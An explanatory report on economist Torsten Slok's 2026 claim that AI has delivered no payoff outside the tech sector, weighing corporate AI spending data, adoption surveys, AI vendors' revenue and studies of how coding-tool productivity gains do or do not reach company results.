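# Torsten Slok's claim that AI has delivered no financial payoff outside Big Tech

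## What Torsten Slok claimed in October 2026

On 24 October 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the American investment firm Apollo Global Management, wrote that artificial intelligence had "delivered zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". The sentence opens *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, a short note in Apollo's daily newsletter. His main evidence was that sales per employee and profit margins had risen at seven very large companies, nearly all of them technology firms, but stayed flat across the rest of the main US share index.

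A great deal of money depends on whether he is right. That same month, Slok, van Steenis and colleagues (2026), in *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*, put expected capital investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $892 billion for 2026, up from the $465 billion analysts had expected a year earlier. Apollo's economists treat this spending as a proxy for the AI buildout, and much of the return on it has to come from other companies that pay to use AI. If those companies get nothing for their money, they will presumably stop paying. Investors were already nervous. AI-related assets had fallen that autumn, and another Apollo note, *Could an AI Reset Expose a Stagflationary Economy?*, had named the fall "The AI Reset".

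### Slok, Apollo and the Daily Spark

According to the podcast page *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI* (Kotlikoff, 2026), Slok worked at the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, then spent 15 years on the "sell side", the part of the finance industry that writes research for investors to win their business. He joined Apollo in 2020. His newsletter, the Daily Spark, typically consists of one or more charts, some short paragraphs and a sentence that starts "The bottom line is". He names his data providers under the charts but explains little about his method, which matters more for a sweeping claim than for a note on a narrow topic such as diamond prices.

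Apollo manages roughly $1 trillion, according to TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026). Lending is a large part of its business. On Apollo's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), management reported $74 billion of originations (new loans and other financing the firm arranges) in a single quarter. That total excludes a deal with the chip designer Broadcom, which management described as the largest ever in its sector.

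These interests could bias Apollo for or against AI. Apollo sells credit, which is easier to sell when shares look expensive. On 20 November, Slok (2026) told readers of *The Daily Spark* that high-quality corporate bonds now offered a better yield than shares, with less volatility, while "the AI trade" was wobbling. But Apollo also finances a chip designer, so it could lose money if the AI boom ended badly. These interests don't make Slok's figures wrong, and Apollo attaches a disclaimer to the notes that the opinions are not necessarily its own, but the newsletter still comes from a company that sells investments.

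### Seven companies and the other 493

The S&P 500 is a stock index of about 500 of the largest companies listed in the United States. Investors call seven of them the Magnificent Seven: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Slok calls the others the S&P 493.

Slok's phrase "outside of tech" describes the S&P 493 only loosely. The group, which he writes is flat, includes banks, hospital operators and supermarkets, but also many companies that sell AI hardware and software, such as Broadcom and Oracle. Oracle is one of the five big data-center investors in Apollo's own figures. Tesla, which mostly sells cars, counts among the seven companies left out of the 493.

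The argument depends on four more terms. Revenue per worker is a company's sales divided by its number of employees, and Slok adjusts it for inflation. A profit margin is profit as a percentage of sales. Productivity can mean labor productivity, which is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation, or total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that more labor and capital do not explain. A token is the small unit of text that AI providers use to measure and bill the use of their models, so "token spending" is what a company pays for that use.

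### The note of 24 October

Slok first looked at company accounts. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in the Fortune article *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker is rising for the Magnificent Seven and flat for the S&P 493, and that profit margins show the same split. Slok also saw no lift from AI in productivity growth across the whole economy. He used the San Francisco Fed's estimate of total factor productivity, in the version that adjusts for how hard firms are working their existing workers and machines. Without that adjustment, extra output from working them harder can look like technical progress.

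Slok next wrote that mainstream companies see no effect on the bottom line, so they are pulling back and starting to see token spending as "a cost center that weighs on margins". Venture-backed companies, he wrote, are meanwhile buying more and more tokens. For this he cited the AI index of Ramp, a corporate card and payments company, and the work of its chief economist, Ara Kharazian. He wrote that mainstream corporate America does not need the latest model and won't pay for it.

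Slok concluded from this that the macroeconomic effects "will be very limited" as long as token spending and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step work with little supervision) remain in a small part of the economy. He did not predict whether they would stay there. In his view, the outcome depended on the S&P 493, and he ended by asking whether mainstream companies can turn ever cheaper AI into revenue and margins. He suspected this would be hard because business depends mostly on judgment and also, in a passage that TechSpot quotes, on accountability and trust.

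The flat lines on the chart support the claim in the note's title that there are "no signs" of a payoff. "Zero financial payoff" is a stronger claim, because it means that revenue per worker and margins at these companies would be the same if AI had never arrived. Flat lines can't establish that, since they don't show what would have happened without AI. If AI cut a company's costs by 1% in a year when higher fuel prices raised them by 1%, its margin would be flat even though the payoff was real. This is plausible, since Lichtenberg reports that gasoline, diesel and jet fuel prices were back near or above their spring highs in the week Slok wrote. A small gain could also be too small to see in a total for almost 500 companies.

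The claim about behavior has a similar gap. Purchase data can show that a company buys few tokens, but can hardly show why. The company may have found no benefit, or found that a cheap model meets its needs.

Two days after the note, Jan Hatzius, chief economist of the bank Goldman Sachs, sent clients a more hopeful view. He agreed that the AI boom's boost to growth would soon peak, in late 2026 or early 2027, but his base case was that AI investment would eventually pay off in higher productivity and in profits across the economy. He also reported an early effect outside tech. Outside manufacturing, US industries where more firms regularly use AI now tend to have slower employment growth and higher unemployment. This is a correlation and concerns jobs, not profits, but it is some evidence against the idea that AI has had no effect yet outside the technology sector.

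### How his position developed

Sixteen months earlier, Slok had expected AI to raise productivity soon. In a note titled "Productivity Gains Are Coming", he cited a Census Bureau survey in which 9% of firms reported using AI to help produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. He wrote that the rising trend made a rise in productivity more likely "over the coming quarters". The economist Brad DeLong quoted the passage on 24 June 2025 and asked how large the rise would be. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* (2025), he argued that AI would need quite a while, at least by the standards of financial markets, just as factories took decades to reorganize around the electric motor. Slok's view of the timing is now much closer to DeLong's.

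By February 2026, Slok was reporting in Apollo's *No Impact of AI Expected for Corporate Earnings Outside Tech* that analysts had significantly raised their earnings forecasts for the Magnificent Seven since the tariff announcements of April 2025, but had left those for the S&P 493 basically unchanged. Days later he updated a famous remark about computers by the economist Robert Solow, saying "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Ma (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the data*, reports that Slok answered "Maybe not" to the objection that new technologies often show up late in the statistics.

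The February argument also explains why Slok keeps focusing on AI's customers. He argued that early innovators in computing in the 1980s could charge monopoly prices until rivals caught up, but that developers of language models compete so fiercely that prices for users have fallen toward zero. On this argument, AI's economic value has to come from what its users do with it.

Slok was not gloomy about the technology itself. "We are in the midst of an AI revolution," he wrote in *The Daily Spark* on 12 April, discussing a survey in which finance chiefs expected AI to speed up decisions and raise output per worker, with employment about the same. In *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills*, published on 12 June, Slok (2026) described companies buying so many more tokens as prices fell that their total bill rose.

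In his summer notes, Slok considered what would happen if AI's customers were slow to profit from it. On 30 June, in *AI: The ROI Runway Could Be Long Outside the Tech Sector* (2026; ROI is return on investment), he wrote that the value of AI companies "rests entirely on the promise" of higher margins at the S&P 493. He argued that software companies can build AI into their products almost overnight, but hospitals, banks, utilities and manufacturers must first rework their processes and sort out their data. If the gains took five years rather than five months, he said, share prices would have to fall. On 9 July, in Apollo's *A Slower AI Payoff Would Be Everyone's Problem* (2026), he warned that a slow payoff could push the whole economy into recession.

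In February Slok wrote that analysts expected no AI gain in the earnings of the S&P 493, but in June he wrote that AI share prices depended entirely on such a gain. Both can be true if earnings forecasts cover only the next year or two while share prices reflect expectations much further ahead, or if investors in AI companies haven't thought hard about where their customers' money will come from. Slok did not say which explanation he had in mind.

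On 9 August, in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, Slok (2026) reviewed the sectors outside tech and found margins "flat, cyclical or worse". He concluded that the boom was showing up in the margins of companies that sell AI, but not of those that buy it. The October note makes mostly the same argument but describes spending differently. In August Slok wrote that "the S&P 493 is spending heavily on AI"; eleven weeks later he wrote that mainstream companies were pulling back and that token spending was limited to a small part of the economy. Companies may have changed course, or Slok may have had a wider kind of AI spending in mind in August. The level of spending affects what "zero" means, because earning nothing from heavy spending is a bad result for AI, while companies that have barely spent shouldn't expect much of a result yet.

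Slok sounded more positive in November. On 15 November he wrote that AI creates far more jobs than it displaces and makes it much easier to start a business. Boston University economist Kotlikoff interviewed him for a podcast published on 23 November, and described Slok as cautiously optimistic and more optimistic than himself. In the podcast, Slok still saw no sign of AI in aggregate labor productivity or employment, and he accepted that AI would need to deliver major productivity gains to justify the spending so far.

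Slok's reading of the data has hardly changed since February 2026, but his tone has, and so has the date by which he expects results. By his own account, the productivity gains he thought likely in the quarters after June 2025 had not appeared five quarters later.

### What he did not claim

Slok's figures are totals for a group, and he did not write that no company has gained from AI. A flat total can hide some companies' gains if others lose. Individual successes are easy enough to find. Alongside the June note, Rogelberg (2026), in *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype*, reports that the digital services company Ricoh tripled the productivity of a division that processes insurance claims, after a slow and expensive start.

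He also left open the possibility that AI will pay off. Rogelberg reports that Slok thinks the gains may come eventually, and the whole June note is about how long they will take. In October, Slok wrote that turning cheap AI into profit "may be harder than it sounds", which expresses doubt but does not rule out a profit.

Slok does think AI matters to the economy today. On 19 November he estimated that AI investment had added roughly 1.3 percentage points to US growth over three quarters, about 65% of the total, though he did not subtract imported equipment. This is consistent with the "very limited" effects he described in October, because the October note is about the use of AI, not investment in it. Building data centers adds to GDP as the money is spent, whether or not anyone ever profits from using them.

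### From spending to share prices

For AI to pay off in the way that investors in AI companies need, several things have to happen, roughly in this order:

1. Companies outside Big Tech spend enough on AI for it to matter.
2. Their employees get tasks done faster or better.
3. The time saved turns into more output per worker, which means that the company sells more or employs fewer people.
4. The company keeps part of the gain as profit. It could also lose it to customers through lower prices, or to the AI provider through fees.
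5. Enough companies manage this for national productivity to rise.
6. Customers go on paying for AI out of the proceeds, and the sellers' earnings grow into their share prices.

Slok's October evidence is mostly about output per worker, profit and national productivity. He uses flat readings on these measures to explain why companies are cutting their token bills, and in the summer notes he uses them to infer a fall in share prices. But the readings could be flat because companies have bought too little AI to make a noticeable difference, or because they have bought plenty and failed to turn the saved hours into anything they could sell.

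Kotlikoff and Slok also discussed the possibility that AI raises productivity dramatically but never earns enough profit to justify the investment. Shareholders would lose badly, but Kotlikoff thinks the country would be better off unless the fall in share prices caused a recession.

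## How much companies outside Big Tech spend on AI

Slok wrote in October that mainstream companies were pulling back from AI because it did nothing for their profits. But the spending data he cited suggest that most companies outside tech spend very little on AI and that their spending has been growing.

### Seats, tokens and agents

Companies mostly either buy seats, which are monthly subscriptions for individual employees, or pay for usage, measured in tokens. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells both. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, lists a standard team seat at $20 a month with annual billing. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much.

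Agents can make the metered bill much larger than the subscription. To fix a bug, an agent calls the model repeatedly as it reads files, edits them, runs tests and reads the results. If one such job used 2 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, it would cost $10 on Opus 5.5, before any discount for reusing text. Two of these jobs every working day would cost about $420 a month per employee.

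Such bills are hard to budget for. In April, Ramp (2026) reported that the biggest spenders' AI costs jump by 50% or more in about one month out of four. According to Sacra, usage charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, a letter written with Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian, found that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Token use would hold up at weekends if agents worked around the clock without people, so they concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use. They seem right that employees start most of it, but whether employees supervise it is less certain, since an agent that someone starts on Tuesday afternoon and leaves running all night would look the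 same in this data as a supervised one.

### How many companies use AI

Ramp measures AI adoption as the share of businesses on its platform that paid for AI. Its economists calculate this share from card payments and invoices, as Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains. The sample now exceeds 85,000 US businesses. The share was 56.8% in October 2026, according to Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

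However, Ramp's customers skew toward startups and tech-forward firms, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). The count leaves out free tools, and probably most AI bundled with other software. Ramp also benefits when finance departments worry about AI costs, because it now sells software for tracking token bills. Ramp says the software can cut monthly spending by 12%, according to Bacudo's *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams* (2026).

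According to Poleg, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks employers of all sizes outside farming about their AI use in the last two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use at 17% to 20% of firms between December 2025 and May 2026. TechInformed later compared a Census figure of 22% with Ramp's 56% for July.

The Census figure understates how common AI is in the places where most people work, because it counts a firm with three employees as much as one with 30,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the rate rose from 18% to 32% when firms were weighted by employment. The answer also depends on whether the person filling in the form knows what colleagues are doing. When workers are surveyed instead, about 41% report using generative AI for work, according to *Monitoring AI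 Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

| Who counts as a user | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp customers that paid for AI | 56.8% | October 2026 |
| All employers, by the Census survey | 22% | mid-2026 |
| Employers with 250 or more workers, same survey | 37% | spring 2026 |
| All employers, weighted by employment | 32% | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | about 41% | November 2025 |

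The figure for larger employers comes from Your AI Reference (2026), which summarized the Census review. Of these figures, it covers the companies most like the S&P 493, though a company with 250 workers would be tiny for that index.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau widened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The 9% that Slok cited in June 2025 came from the narrower question, so the new wording accounts for part of the rise from 9% to 22%.

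The New York Fed's surveys are narrower. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) covers firms in New York and northern New Jersey and looks at how AI affects their workforces. *AI Adoption and Employment Expectations* (Aarons and Sarkar, 2026) uses a 2025 survey of small-business owners to study what AI users expected of their revenue and employment over the next 12 months. Both are poor guides to the S&P 493, because the first covers one region and the second covers only small businesses. The second also reports the revenue owners expected, not what they earned.

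All of these surveys count a company as a user whether it has one chatbot subscription or a thousand agents. How much a company spends matters more for a claim about financial payoff.

### Ramp's October index

When Slok wrote his note, the newest edition of Ramp's index was "Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3", published on 14 October. It covered September, when 55.9% of customers paid for AI, and reported two months of almost no growth in token spending.

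The averages hide large differences between firms. Among the top 1% of firms by AI spending per employee, the typical firm spent $9,568 per employee in September. In the top 10%, the typical firm spent $813. The median firm spent $15.70 per employee, less than the price of a $20 seat.

SaaStr emphasized a stall among the top 1% of spenders, whose spending per employee fell 13% in August and recovered most of that in September, ending 3.1% below July. But Ramp has revised its July estimate by far more than 3.1%. The estimate began at about $7,400, rose to $7,976 in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* after more transactions came in, and reached $9,873 in the October edition, a third above the first estimate. Ramp warns that the top 1% is a small group and its figure is volatile, so a 3% dip could easily be noise. In October the figure reached a new high of about $10,200.

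The finding that spending is concentrated in a few firms is more reliable. Ramp had earlier found that 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and Kharazian repeated the figure in November. The firms in that 1% are mostly venture-backed companies in tech, finance and technical services. TechInformed reports median monthly spending of $76 per employee at venture-backed businesses and $7 at those owned by private equity firms.

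Most of the money also goes to engineering teams, which accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The share for customer service and support rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because companies are putting chatbots on their help desks. This is the best sign in Ramp's data that AI use is spreading beyond programmers, though Kharazian expects much of the customer service work to go to cheaper models.

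### Are mainstream companies pulling back?

Slok is right that a small part of the economy does most of the token spending, but the evidence for a pullback is weaker. Ramp's median firm spent $11.38 per employee a month on AI when Ramp launched the new version of its index, and $16.32 in October. Revisions may explain some of the increase, but spending doesn't appear to have fallen. Kharazian himself complains that growth outside the heaviest users is sluggish.

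The well-known cutbacks happened at companies that had been spending heavily. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* describes a year in which average monthly token spending rose 13-fold and many companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible. Uber then used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that Uber capped employees' AI use and that a top executive found the cost "harder to justify". Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of token use because employees were running throwaway tasks to climb it.

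Uber belongs to the S&P 493, and its doubts about AI's value are evidence for Slok's claim. But it is also a technology company that was spending at three times its planned rate, so a cap on that spending may only have brought it back to plan. A supermarket chain that never had a token budget can't cut back in the same way.

Flat spending doesn't show that interest in AI is falling, because the price of tokens has been dropping fast and the same money buys more of them. Ramp's effective price, the average its customers paid per million tokens, fell 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to $0.68. A company with the same bill in both months would have bought 69% more tokens in September. In its November update, Ramp put the latest monthly fall at 21%, while total AI spending rose 1.65% in October. That implies roughly 29% more tokens in a single month, although some of the spending was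 on subscriptions.

When Slok wrote about cheaper tokens and bigger bills in June, token use was still rising fast enough to outweigh falling prices, which favored the AI companies. By late summer the two effects roughly cancelled out. This is bad for a company that sells tokens, but customers were still using more of them.

The gap between spending and use is wider when use is measured by the work done. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month on AI to sort insurance claims, and the cost of this work falls at the same rate. A year later, the same work costs about $770. If the company then halves its budget to $5,000, it can sort 6.5 times as many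 claims as before, but an economist who saw only its spending would conclude that it was cutting back on AI.

In practice, companies won't save quite that much. Epoch AI's figure reflects both cheaper tokens and better models, rather than the price per token alone, and a company gets the full benefit only if it keeps moving the same work to whichever model does it most cheaply. Between March and September, Ramp's price per token fell at a rate of a little under threefold a year. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of work, since a badly designed agent can use millions of them and achieve nothing.

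Ramp's effective price is falling partly because customers are switching to cheaper models. Some businesses told Ramp that they now set a cheaper model as the company-wide default, which supports Slok's remark that mainstream companies don't need the latest model. Still, the most advanced models accounted for 69.5% of spending by Ramp's customers in October, slightly more than the month before, although the heaviest spenders dominate that total.

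### Who pays OpenAI and Anthropic

Revenue is rising quickly at Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that customers aren't giving up on AI. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Sacra's summary of its filings. Its revenue for those nine months was 13 times what it was a year earlier. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times what it was a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The two companies' totals aren't directly comparable. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share, about 20 cents, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

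Anthropic's growth slowed over the summer. Its quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second. The company estimated that price cuts had cost it about $600 million, which would explain some 40% of the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, offers other reasons, including unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI. Even so, Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's growth slowed in the autumn. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026).

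Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, so it has had to disclose something about whether the many customers paying for AI include the companies Slok has in mind. It submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to US regulators on 26 October, two days after Slok's note, and amended it a week later. Sacra reports from the amended filing that 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months. Together they accounted for 74% of revenue, or about $2.2 million each on average. The five largest customers made up about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, though their share fell to 21% in the third quarter.

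The filing also reports a retention rate of about 900%, which means that customers who were already buying a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much in total. An increase that large is hard to reconcile with a general pullback. But a few very large customers could account for most of it, and the retention rate doesn't show how many of the others cut their spending.

The 11,900 large accounts also don't show that ordinary companies have embraced AI, because a large employer can spend a lot in total but little per employee. At the rate of Ramp's median firm, a company with about 510 employees would spend $100,000 a year on AI. A retailer with 50,000 employees would spend nearly $10 million a year and look like a major customer, even though it was paying only about $16 per employee a month. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. If it paid $20 a month for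 each, it would spend about $113 million a year, well under 1% of Anthropic's current annual rate of revenue.

Some of the largest buyers probably resell what they buy. Sacra mentions Spellbook, which buys AI models from developers such as OpenAI and sells contract-review software. When a bank's lawyers use a product like that, the bank pays for AI indirectly, but the AI developer records the revenue as coming from a software company. So mainstream companies may buy more AI than the accounts of Ramp or Anthropic suggest, though nobody has published a good estimate of how much more.

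### What such a small bill could do to profits

The companies in the S&P 493 are mostly much larger than Ramp's customers, and they seem to spend even less per person. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, estimates that the median Fortune 500 company spends well below $100 per employee a year on AI. Many of the more tech-forward Fortune 500 companies spend well under $2,000.

Suppose a company has sales of $400,000 per employee and spends $100 per employee on AI. If every dollar spent on AI produces $3 of benefit, the company gains $200 per employee after costs, and its profit margin rises by 0.05 percentage points. Nobody could see that increase on a chart of the S&P 493's profit margins. If the company spent $2,000 per employee, the same rate of return would raise its margin by one percentage point, which might be visible.

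Spending this low weakens Slok's case. A bill of $100 per employee can hardly be "a cost center that weighs on margins", and flat margins don't show that AI fails to pay off when companies have bought so little of it. But the estimate may leave out large costs, such as AI features inside other software, consultants, and the time employees spend sorting out data and redesigning work. If these costs are many times the token bill, the lack of a visible return is a more serious problem than it appears from the token bill alone.

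## Why faster tasks may not raise a company's results

A company can also buy a lot of AI without any gain showing up in its accounts. For faster tasks to produce a gain, employees have to save more time than they spend checking the results, and the rest of the process has to keep pace. The company then has to sell the extra output or cut the hours it no longer needs.

### How much of the work gets faster

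Suppose a bank needs ten hours of staff time for each business loan, and three of those hours go on writing up the case for lending. If AI halves the writing time, a loan takes eight and a half hours, and the same staff can handle about 18% more loans. The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the process that AI affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. For the bank, p is 0.3 and s is 2, so the speedup is 1 / (0.7 + 0.15), or 1.18. Even if AI wrote the case instantly, the bank could handle only 43% more loans, because the other seven hours of work would remain.

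*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) makes a similar adjustment for programmers. In lab experiments, programmers with AI finished tasks 21% to 55% faster. If they use AI for 30% of their work, the overall effect shrinks to between 6.3% and 16.5%.

Most people use AI for only a small part of their work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and American employees in a companion survey reported about 1.8 hours. If AI doubles an employee's speed for 1.8 hours of a 40-hour week, the employee does 41.8 hours' worth of work, a gain of 4.5% before subtracting any time spent checking the results.

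### Checking and correcting

If a loan officer at the bank spends half an hour checking what the AI wrote, each loan takes nine hours and the gain falls from 18% to 11%. An hour and a half of checking would eliminate the gain.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a randomized trial from 2025 in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 19% on code they already knew well. The trial used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's, so the number is out of date. But people still have to check the AI's work. The paper also mentions a physicist supervising an AI coding agent who caught an invalid calculation, even though the code had passed its numerical tests. Somebody with less training would probably have missed it, and people with that much training are expensive.

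Storm, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, expects AI's productivity gains to disappoint for this kind of reason. He argues that people have to monitor the tools and fix their mistakes, and that bad code accumulates until it threatens the business. Researchers have to measure whether these problems outweigh the gains, and the most detailed measurements so far come from software development.

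### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

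AI may not have caused the whole increase. The early adopters were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they started using the tools, so simply comparing users with non-users would have greatly overstated AI's effect. The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. By this method, AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026 and could have come from AI (better models, for example) or from something else, so the researchers put the true multiple somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09.

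Even the lower figure is uncertain. Two alternative methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue, however, that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

The developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But reviewers had more work, because the number of pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

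The company coped by letting AI do much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But this is a fairly crude test that would miss code that works today but that nobody at the company understands well enough to fix in two years.

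Spending on tokens for Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI accounts for between 14 and 23 of each developer's monthly pull requests, each extra one cost roughly $37 to $61 in tokens, which is little next to an engineer's salary. Whether the company made money on them depends on what the changes were worth to its customers, which a count of pull requests doesn't measure.

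### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed developers' work through to the release of a product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's internal records to see when each developer first adopted an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Developers with no recorded adoption in the same year would have been a less reliable comparison, since many of them were probably using AI privately.

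Demirer and colleagues' data cover three generations of coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table shows their findings for all three combined. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
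| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Lines of code are a poor measure of output because AI tends to write wordy code, but the gain keeps shrinking further down the table, in measures that wordiness affects much less.

Their explanation is that each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with human effort, and that one is a poor substitute for the other. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two must always come in fixed proportions. In the standard version of such a model, with their estimates filled in, the output of a stage is:

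output = (0.75 × u^−3 + 0.25 × h^−3)^(−1/3)

Here u is the work arriving from the previous stage and h is the human effort at this one, both set to 1 before AI. If twice as much work arrives and human effort stays the same, the stage produces 43% more. With that effort, it can never produce more than 59% extra, however much work arrives. After several such stages, little of the original gain is left. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%. Applying the formula five times to that increase gives a rise of about 9% in releases, compared with a measured rise of 10%.

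The researchers chose the values to fit the autocomplete data, so the close match isn't independent evidence. The same values underpredict the newer agents' effect on pull requests, which is more informative because it suggests that agents have begun to help with the later stages as well as with writing code. If so, more of the gain should reach finished products as the tools improve.

### Whether anyone wants the extra output

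More releases help a company only if people use them. Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in the big app stores. Apple's store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Google's Android store had been shrinking for years and recovered modestly.

Use of new apps did not rise with supply. The researchers added up the downloads (or, for Apple, the ratings) that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling in all three stores. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be bad, or people may not be finding them, and the data don't show which.

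It is unclear how far this applies to the S&P 493. The study leaves out enterprise software and the programs that companies write for their own use. Those internal programs are most of what a bank's or a retailer's programmers produce, and they don't need to attract downloads to be worth having. But the same problem comes up in other work. The bank that can now process 18% more loans doesn't automatically get 18% more creditworthy borrowers. If demand stays the same, AI helps the bank's results only by reducing what it spends on staff.

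### What happens to the saved hours

A salaried employee who finishes early costs the company as much as before. Boston Consulting Group surveyed about 12,000 frontline employees for a 2026 report, and 42% said regular AI use saved them eight hours a week. According to Rogelberg, most said they had little or no guidance on how to use the time, and half said they weren't spending it on more strategic work.

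I'd be suspicious of the eight hours, if only because people are poor judges of this.

He and colleagues cite early studies of coding tools in which developers felt positive about the effect on their work, but the measured gains were modest or absent. Even when the time savings are real, managers may not be able to find them. According to The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains...*, output in knowledge work is hard to measure, so managers can't act on the gains and daily operations absorb them.

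Ricoh tripled the productivity of its insurance-claims division, but staff numbers fell only from 44 to 39. Rogelberg reports that the company paid about $500,000 to consultants and $200,000 a month in AI fees, and that the process cost three times as much as having employees do the work by hand. The fees came to $480,000 a year for each job eliminated, so cutting staff could never have paid for the project. If productivity here means claims per employee, the division must have been handling about 2.7 times as many claims as before. The project could only pay off if Ricoh had that many more claims to process.

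Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives in late 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Productivity gains were larger at firms that invested in AI to improve their products or to reach and serve customers better. Firms that invested to reduce labor costs showed no reliable gain.

### What happens at whole companies

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's sales per employee over the past three years. The average gain across all firms was 0.29%, which is too small to see on a chart of the S&P 493. Over the next three years, the executives expected an average gain of 1.4%, and 2.3% in the United States.

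Baslandze and colleagues got a somewhat higher figure by asking finance chiefs how much AI had changed revenue and employment. Their answers implied that AI had raised revenue per worker by 0.6% in 2025, and they expected 1.8% for 2026. When they estimated the effect on output per worker directly, their figures were higher, at about 1.7% for small firms and 2.1% for large ones. The researchers think revenue will catch up after a delay, an idea known as the productivity J-curve. The finance chiefs may also be overrating a tool they have just paid for.

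Both surveys ask executives to estimate AI's effect because comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't would be misleading. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms are more likely to use AI, after allowing for size, pay and industry, so AI users would look more productive than other firms even if AI did nothing. Asking executives avoids this problem but relies on their guesses, and an executive who sees sales rise by 4% can't easily tell how much of that came from AI.

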